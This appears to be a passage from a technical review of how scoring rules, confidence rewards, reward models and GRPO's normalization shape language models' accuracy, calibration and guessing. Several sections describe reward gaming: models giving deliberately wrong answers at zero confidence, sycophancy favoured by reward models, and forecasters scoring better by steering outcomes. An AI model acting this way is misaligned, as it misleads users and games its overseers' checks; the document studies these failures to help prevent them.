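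In the researchers' own test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. The older model answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. It scored lower because it declined more questions, not because it was less able to answer them. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

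False statements can originate in pretraining, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a classifier can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the accuracy reward gives no credit for declining.

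### Penalties for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to subtract something for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, then answering has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the developer sets L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

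No single threshold suits every question, because an invented weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous while an invented acronym does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

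One experiment tested how scoring affects a developer's choices by giving four frontier models a simple safeguard against false answers. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Each cell of the table shows the average score without the safeguard, followed by the average score with it.

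| Model | No penalty, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

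Under ordinary accuracy the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer watching that number would reject it. It helped in every case once the rubric was open, as Kalai and colleagues emphasize, but with a penalty of 1 it helped whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty explains most of the improvement. The gains in the second column aren't directly comparable with the losses in the first, because the safeguard worked differently there, with the model picking the better of its two answers and never abstaining.

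Stating the penalty did change the models' behaviour without the safeguard. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often and scored below zero, lower than they would have scored by declining every question. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show whether models rewarded under stated penalties would learn to do better.

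### How often frontier models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, scores models with a penalty of 1. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The two lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46 on a scale from −100 to 100. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which, combined with its hallucination rate, implies it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. The net score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If the penalty were nine times as large, Carbon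 would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

Newer models do not always guess less than their predecessors. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions. It was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the net score did not change. For OpenAI's models, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Differences in training rewards are one possible cause of these patterns, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

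### When a deliberate error earns more than an honest attempt

Rewards for stated confidence also need to be checked for which behaviour they favour. RLCR's reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its actual probability of being right.

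Both properties follow from the Brier algebra. The expected reward is the chance p of earning the accuracy point minus the expected Brier score:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is q = p, which leaves p². Since p² rises with p, a better answer always earns more.

Now suppose that a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier term. The expected reward becomes

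p − 2[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p(2p − 1) − 2(q − p)²

With the Brier term doubled, the best confidence is still q = p, so the reward encourages truthful confidence as well as before. But the best expected reward for an honest attempt is now p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0. If the model has a 0.3 chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, so the model does better by giving the deliberately wrong answer. Under RLCR's reward, the same attempt has an expected reward of 0.09.

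More generally, with k Brier terms, giving up is better whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 75% for four terms. RLCR gives the Brier term a weight of 1, the largest that avoids this problem, but the incentive to try is still weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under the accuracy reward.

The log score causes the same problem more severely because its penalties are unbounded. If the reward is the accuracy reward minus the log score, giving up is better whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to other proper scoring rules only if the rules are bounded and the accuracy reward is large enough relative to them.

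### A test for any confidence reward

Tan and colleagues call this problem confidence reward hacking. They reduce their three conditions for a sound confidence reward to a quick check for developers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one.

The truth can be the best confidence only if a small change in c gains nothing on average when c is already the true chance. That requires

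c × (slope of f) + (1 − c) × (slope of g) = 0

at every c. If this holds, and f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, then one comparison remains. At a confidence of zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The reason is that, when confidence is truthful, the expected reward rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). The gap between f and g is smallest at zero, so if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere.

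| Reward | Right answer at zero confidence | Wrong answer at zero confidence | Best expected reward | Giving up is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | p | never |
| Accuracy minus Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | p² | never |
| Accuracy minus twice Brier | −1 | 0 | p(2p − 1) | p is below 0.5 |
| Accuracy minus log score | no lower limit | 0 | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p is below about 0.65 |
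| Brier alone | −1 | 0 | −p(1 − p) | the model is less than certain |

The last row shows why a proper scoring rule isn't enough when the same training also shapes the answers. A model can most reliably get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Calibration measures would not reveal the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

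Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with rewards that pass the test and rewards that fail it. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, which rules out that division as a cause of the results. The datasets included HotpotQA, with two paragraphs removed at random from each question, and DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

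| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% | 53.1% / 39.4% / 41.9% |
| Accuracy minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% | 51.1% / 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Accuracy minus twice Brier | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Accuracy minus log score | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

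When the reward was the Brier score or the log score alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. Models trained on rewards that fail the test sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the altered HotpotQA questions, doubling the Brier term reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This matches the algebra, because more of the hard questions have a chance of success below one half.

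The results on the other datasets fit this pattern less well. On DeepMath, the doubled Brier term wiped out accuracy even on easy questions, which the accuracy-trained model got right more than half the time. The best policy under that reward would have been to answer any question with better than even odds, so the model gave up far more often than it should have to maximize reward. On BigMath, another collection of mathematics problems, the same reward did almost no damage, and accuracy on the hard questions was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% under accuracy alone. The model could have earned more reward there by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong, but it did not learn to do so. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds this exploit.

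The slope of p(2p − 1), which is 4p − 1, may be part of the answer. It is negative below p = 0.25 and positive above it. A model that starts with a 10% chance on a question loses reward by improving to 20%, so small training steps push it towards giving up. A model that starts at 40% gains from each small improvement, even though giving up would currently earn more.

A developer can make the log score safe by giving it a smaller weight and ruling out extreme confidences. With a weight of 1/ln 202 (about 0.19) and no confidence below 1/203, a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one. In the experiments, training with this reward gave accuracy close to that of training with the accuracy reward.

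A reward can pass the test and still lower accuracy. One that passes gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid, and on DeepMath it lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy questions and from 39.4% to 22.6% on medium ones. They describe accuracy under the passing rewards as largely similar to accuracy under the accuracy reward, and the hybrid is the clearest exception. For small p, its best expected reward is only about half of RLCR's, so it gives even less incentive to try on hard questions. That may be why accuracy fell, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

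### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Models tend to err in the direction that their reward penalizes less, so Tan and colleagues place the passing rewards on a spectrum. A result connecting confidence rewards to Kalai's penalties makes the order easy to understand.

In one kind of exam, the examiner draws a hidden threshold t at random. The model states a confidence c in its answer, and the examiner counts the answer only if c is above t. A counted answer scores 1 if it is right and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and an uncounted answer scores 0. Averaging the score over the possible thresholds gives a reward that depends only on c and on whether the answer is right. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is such an average, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. RLCR's reward is the average when the thresholds have density 2(1 − t),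 which makes low thresholds more common than high ones. This reward is 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, a model that gives its confidence as 0.8 scores worse on average only when the threshold falls between 0.6 and 0.8, because the examiner then counts an answer that should have been withheld. A model that gives 0.4 scores worse only when the threshold falls between 0.4 and 0.6, because the examiner then leaves out an answer that should have been counted. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the average score only slightly if high thresholds are rare.

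| Reward | Thresholds | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | mostly low | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy minus Brier (RLCR) | more low than high | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | equally spread | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The accuracy reward is at the overconfident end of the spectrum. It does not penalise overstating or understating confidence, so it does not by itself push models in either direction, and the overconfidence of models trained with it must have some other source. The main exception to the spectrum's order in the experiments was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses counted as wrong because their format was invalid.

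A developer could use the spectrum to choose a reward that suits the model's purpose, such as one that penalizes overstatement more heavily for a model that gives medical advice. The best confidence to state is still the true one, so the choice matters only to the extent that training is imperfect.

### Graders that mark wrongly

All of this algebra assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. In training, the outcome is whatever the grader records. Suppose that it rejects a share b of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones. The chance that it marks an answer right is then

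m = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score when the model's stated confidence equals m, the probability that the grader marks the answer correct. This may differ noticeably from p, the probability that the answer is correct. If a grader requires an exact string match and rejects 20% of right answers for their wording, a model that is right 90% of the time maximises its expected score by stating 72% confidence. The model will then appear perfectly calibrated to anyone who uses the same grader to measure calibration. Tan and colleagues list this effect of grading errors on confidence among the limitations of their method.

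If a grader's rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, the answer most likely to be right is also most likely to be marked right. The grader's mistakes do more damage when they depend on style. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use language models as judges, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 5% of short wrong answers and 30% of long wrong ones. A short answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has a 0.62 chance of acceptance, while a long answer with a 0.5 chance of being right has a 0.65 chance. The reward then favours the long answer, although it is less likely to be right, and favours stating 65% confidence in it. More training questions would not help, because the judge would have the same bias on all of them.

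### Reward models that prefer confidence and agreement

Many requests have no answer key, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then use its score as the reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking.

Researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some right and wrong answers. A sound reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong one. All five reward models tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. A language model trained on such scores would score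 higher by dropping its hedges, even on wrong answers.

The researchers tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, by adding a user's suggested answer to the question. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. A lack of knowledge does not explain this result, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion.

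Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction from later activations. This substantially reduced the bias against hedging in all five models without lowering accuracy on a general test. The technique failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other damage.

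This study examined rewards without training a language model on them, and a biased reward need not produce a large effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for words that express certainty. Despite the paper's title, expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions only went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases, so it may have produced relatively few agreeing responses for the reward to reinforce. The exam questions also contained no planted answers, so the test could detect only whether sycophancy training affected the model's confidence on ordinary questions.

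### Forecasts that influence the outcome

A scoring rule is proper on the assumption that the stated probability doesn't affect the outcome, but some forecasts do affect it. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

Suppose that the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.5q when the forecaster publishes a probability of q. Only one forecast is accurate after people have reacted to it, namely q = 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For other forecasts, substituting 0.2 + 0.5q for p in the Brier formula gives

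expected Brier score = 0.20 + 0.1q

This is lowest at q = 0, so a forecaster who wants the best score should announce that failure is impossible, even though the true chance is then 20%. The forecast is less accurate, but it calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

The cause is the term p(1 − p) in the expected Brier score. When the forecast can't affect p, that term is constant and the forecaster can only reduce the error (q − p)². When the forecast does affect p, the forecaster can also lower the score by pushing p towards 0 or 1, so the scoring rule rewards control over events as well as knowledge of them. If the event's probability always becomes whatever the forecaster announces, every forecast is accurate, and forecasts of 0 and 1 get the best scores.

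This incentive appears when a developer trains a model on the results of live forecasts that people can see and act on. It doesn't appear with questions that have fixed answers or events that were over before training began. The scoring rule assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and the developer can restore that condition by withholding each forecast from people who could act on it until the outcome is known.

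## When the training algorithm distorts a correct reward

A correct reward can still produce an overconfident model, because a policy gradient uses the reward only indirectly, through an advantage that the training algorithm calculates from the rewards of a group of responses. In most versions of GRPO, the last step of that calculation is to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

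### How the division favors exaggeration

In the task, a model states a probability q that an event will happen. The reward is the log score with its sign reversed, so it equals ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome.

Let p be the true chance of the event, and let r₁(q) and r₀(q) be the rewards for stating q when the event does and doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the averages of these rewards over the model's own forecasts. The true advantage of stating q is then

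p × [r₁(q) − μ₁] + (1 − p) × [r₀(q) − μ₀]

Without the division, GRPO's average estimate equals this advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of forecasts in the group. The constant factor doesn't change the direction of training. With the division, the average estimate is approximately

p × [r₁(q) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) × [r₀(q) − μ₀] / σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads of the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. If the two spreads were equal, the division would only change the scale, but they differ once the model leans towards one outcome.

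Suppose the true chance is 0.7, and the model states 0.7 in half of its forecasts and 0.9 in the other half. The rewards for stating 0.7 and 0.9 are −0.36 and −0.11 if the event happens, and −1.20 and −2.30 if it doesn't, so the gap between them is much larger when the event doesn't happen. The table shows the advantage of stating 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
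|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

0.7 is the better forecast because of the large penalty in the second column. The division discards the size of the penalty and keeps only which forecast did better. Since 0.9 does better 70% of the time, training makes the model more likely to forecast 0.9.

A short calculation shows where this process ends. Suppose the forecasts lie in a narrow range around q, with spread s, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Raising the forecast slightly then increases the reward at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the event happens, and reduces it at a rate of 2q if it doesn't. The average rate is

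p × 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) × 2q = 2(p − q)

This is zero at q = p, so training settles at the truth. But the spread of the rewards is about s times the same two rates, so the division cancels them and leaves

p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s

The result no longer depends on the forecast q, so if p is above one half, training pushes the forecast up from any value until it reaches the top of the scale. The same holds for any smooth proper scoring rule, because the two rates are always in the ratio (1 − q) to q. Training also behaves this way when the penalty is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a proper rule.

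Bereket and Leskovec reached a similar conclusion by simulating an event with a true probability of 0.7. The division did no harm when the model's forecasts were spread evenly over the whole scale. When the forecasts clustered near the truth, the division inflated the estimated advantage of overconfident forecasts, and it did so even more when the model was already overconfident. The pattern was the same for the Brier score and the log score.

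### Two experiments

For their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The "model" was a table of adjustable numbers used to select one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and real laboratory data. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The test questions were about genes absent from training. Half of the examples were positive.

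The experiments also included two other policy gradient methods. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a second network. Neither divides by the spread. In each cell, the first figure is for the generated data and the second is for the gene data.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 / 0.292 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 75% / 67% |
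| GRPO without the division | 0.002 / 0.036 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 75% / 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 / 0.040 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 75% / 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 / 0.038 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 75% / 67% |

On the generated data, GRPO with the division ended with forecasts of 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it, matching the calculation. Accuracy depends only on whether the forecast is above 0.5, so it hardly changed in either experiment, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

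The gene experiment produced somewhat more overconfidence than would be expected in practice. The reward on validation questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, but the researchers kept training to see where the forecasts would settle. A developer who stopped at the best validation reward would have a less overconfident model.

The division doesn't always cause overconfidence. *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes and finds that the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. It is harmless only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward with a bonus for varied answers, which should keep two answers in use. With groups of four, the division moved the predicted balance between the answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and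 a trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695.

### Who still divides

The division attracted less attention in mathematics because it is much less harmful with an accuracy reward. Within a group, it multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so right answers still gain and wrong ones still lose. But it changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to the spread with the division and to the square of the spread without it. A question with 1 right answer out of 16 therefore counts 48% as much as a question with 8 right answers with the division, and 23% as much without it.

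*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) still treats the division as part of the standard method. It tested a model of about 1 billion weights on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy was 52.6% with the standard method, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division or the usual adjustment for response length. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs, and the runs lasted only 80 steps.

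Dropping the division can cause problems when a model learns from several rewards at once. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. With the division, 76% of responses had the correct format, and without it none did. RLCR also combined a format reward with others and did not divide, yet Damani and colleagues report that its responses followed the format almost perfectly. *GDPO*'s remedy is to normalize each reward separately, but if one of those rewards were a scoring rule, dividing it by its own spread would bring back the distortion.

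Practice in 2026 is therefore mixed, but recipes that train probabilities tend to omit the division. AlphaBet omits it, citing Bereket and Leskovec. *SanSi* omits it because, with two options, the divided advantages no longer depend on how far the stated probability was from the outcome. Damani and colleagues removed it because this might help the model learn from examples where its confidence is badly wrong. Because they removed it, the division cannot explain the calibration errors that RLCR left in their experiments.

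For ordinary questions, the distortion is strongest when a model answers consistently. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the algorithm divides all their rewards by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they share one outcome, as in the forecasting task. Suppose a model answers each of a set of similar-looking questions consistently and gets 70% of them right. Dividing the rewards makes the all-right groups push its confidence up more strongly than the all-wrong groups push it down, even when its confidence already matches its 70% accuracy.

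### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues instead that no adjustment to the advantage would be enough, because rewards for accuracy and calibration pull a model in opposite directions.

Ma and colleagues assume that a model is overconfident on a question, meaning that its average confidence across all the responses it might give is higher than the share of those responses that are right. They also assume that confidence is higher on average in right responses than in wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises average confidence. Since calibration requires lowering it, they conclude that the gradient for accuracy opposes the gradient for calibration.

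The proof omits an effect that reverses its conclusion, at least for squared error. The calibration error is the gap between c and a, and higher accuracy narrows it by raising a. Suppose training moves a share d of the probability from wrong responses to right ones. Accuracy rises by d, while average confidence rises by d times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference cannot exceed 1, so confidence never rises faster than accuracy.

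For example, suppose half of the responses are right, with an average confidence of 0.9 for right responses and 0.8 for wrong ones. The average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above the accuracy. If 60% of the responses become right, the average confidence rises only to 0.86 and the gap falls to 0.26.

Ma and colleagues' own results fit this correction. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the accuracy reward and tested it on five sets of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and the ECE of the model's written confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372.

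Two objectives can have the same best point even when their gradients oppose each other, as in RLCR's reward. At a stated confidence of 0.2, the Brier term is −0.64 for a right answer and −0.04 for a wrong one, so it is 0.60 higher for the wrong answer. The accuracy term is 1 higher for the right answer, so the total reward is 0.40 higher for the right answer. The total is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

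### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives each part of the response its own reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The accuracy reward applies only to the tokens before the marker, and a calibration reward applies only to the confidence, but both rewards still change the same weights. DCPO also divides each reward by its own spread.

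The table shows average results on the five sets of problems. The accuracy-trained model appears twice because asking it to state a confidence, which it was not trained to do, lowered its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Accuracy reward, written confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
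| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR scored only 0.9 points lower than the accuracy-trained model that wrote its confidence. It was more accurate on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% against 28.3% on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 7.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is about two problems.

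DCPO provides a fairer comparison because it trains the model to state its confidence but rewards the reasoning only for accuracy. RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 points lower than DCPO's. On the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR was less accurate than the accuracy-trained model on all five sets, by 2.4 to 6.7 points, while DCPO stayed within two points of that model. The combined reward therefore seems to reduce accuracy in this setting, although the proof does not explain why.

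### Why RLCR's accuracy cost varies

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. The small loss on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B recurred with OLMo-2 (0.4 points) and Qwen3-8B (0.9 points). When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy on three mathematics datasets averaged 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the accuracy reward, while RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Training on mathematics therefore does not inevitably lead to a substantial loss of accuracy.

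The difficulty of the problems may partly explain this, since RLCR's reward gives only a weak incentive to answer hard questions correctly. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is only 0.2 at 10% confidence. This would fit both the losses on the AIME problems and the results of Tan and colleagues, who did not use the division and found that RLCR's reward reduced accuracy more on difficult mathematics than on the altered HotpotQA questions.

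The division may also contribute. Ma and colleagues include it in their description of GRPO and in DCPO, but do not say whether they used it for RLCR. Their RLCR model's confidences collapsed towards the extremes, while Damani and colleagues' model gave confidences across the whole scale, many of them between 0.4 and 0.8. The division or the harder problems could have caused this collapse.

These two explanations are partly incompatible. If every response in a group states the same low confidence, dividing by the spread restores the full difference between right and wrong answers, so low confidence no longer weakens the incentive to solve the problem. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of responses per question (8 for Ma and colleagues, 32 for Damani and colleagues). Training with RLCR on the same hard problems with and without the division would show how much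 the division matters.

### Absolute error and group averages

DCPO's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. If the target is the outcome of a single response, 1 if correct and 0 if not, this is the plain-distance penalty, which rewards exaggeration. If the response has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty for stating confidence q is p + (1 − 2p)q. This is linear in q, so the best confidence to state is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below.

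The target can instead be the average outcome of the group. If 60% of the responses in a group are right, every response has a target of 0.6, and stating 0.6 gives no penalty. The average of G responses also has a variance G times smaller than that of a single outcome. However, right and wrong responses to the same question have the same target, so the model has no incentive to tell them apart.

DCPO therefore uses a target halfway between the group average and the response's own outcome. In the same example, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the possible targets, so a model that cannot tell which responses are right does best by stating a confidence of 0.8, which is still too high. Squared error would solve this because it is smallest at the mean, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Ma and colleagues have a theorem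 that their method gives calibrated confidence, but it assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error on single outcomes is not one.

The researchers tested five weights for the group average:

| Weight on the group average | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single outcomes only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group average only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

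Training on the group average alone gave the highest ECE, although that target best rewards a truthful average. Its ECE was 0.038 on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, but 0.433 on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 results don't fit very well with Ma and colleagues' suggestion that single outcomes help a model distinguish between responses, because the group average gave a higher AUROC there than single outcomes did (0.836 against 0.723). The model trained on the group average ranked its responses well but was far too confident overall, so it had not learned to lower its confidence enough on much harder problems.

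Another way to prevent extreme confidence is to reward moderate confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a bonus proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when the stated confidence q is 0.5. The bonus moves the confidence that earns the highest expected reward toward 0.5. If a developer adds 0.1 × 4q(1 − q) to a Brier reward, a model with a 0.9 chance of being right does best by stating about 0.79. The bonus also made the agent's confidence somewhat worse at ranking its attempts.

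### Training on the score directly

When the correct answer is known and the model outputs a probability for every option, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly, without sampling answers or calculating advantages. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show that this leads to the same place as a suitable reward. Let πₖ be the model's probability for option k, and let yₖ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The model samples an option and receives the reward yₖ − πₖ. The average policy gradient is

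Σ πₖ(yₖ − πₖ) × gradient of log πₖ = Σ (yₖ − πₖ) × gradient of πₖ

= −½ × gradient of Σ (πₖ − yₖ)²

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so reward training follows the same average direction as supervised training on the Brier score, with only added noise from sampling. Antunes and colleagues recommend reward training when a developer can observe only the result of the option the model chose. For example, an office that sends a letter to one department may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which department was right.

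SanSi compared the two kinds of training on the same model and data, with three runs of each. The reward runs began with 200 steps of supervised training. On 10,027 test questions, accuracy was 72.0% with supervised training and 71.7% with the reward, a difference within the margin of error. ECE was 0.093 with supervised training and 0.076 with the reward. The supervised model was slightly better at lowering its confidence when a question lacked the necessary evidence. These differences may arise because the two methods did not use exactly the same scoring rule: supervised training added the log score to the Brier score.

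Damani and colleagues' experiments include a less direct comparison. They trained one version of their classifier directly on the Brier score. On the mathematics datasets, this classifier had a better Brier score than RLCR (0.15 against 0.17) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). But after training on HotpotQA, its average Brier score on unfamiliar datasets was worse than RLCR's (0.32 against 0.21). Direct training avoids the noise and distortion of a policy gradient, but it does not ensure that calibration carries over to new kinds of questions.

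Direct training is also harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Supervised training can adjust the confidence that follows a given piece of reasoning, but the developer usually has no correct reasoning for the model to copy. The model must then sample its reasoning and learn from the reward, so the way the algorithm calculates advantages still affects what the model learns.

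## Learning probabilities from events that happen only once

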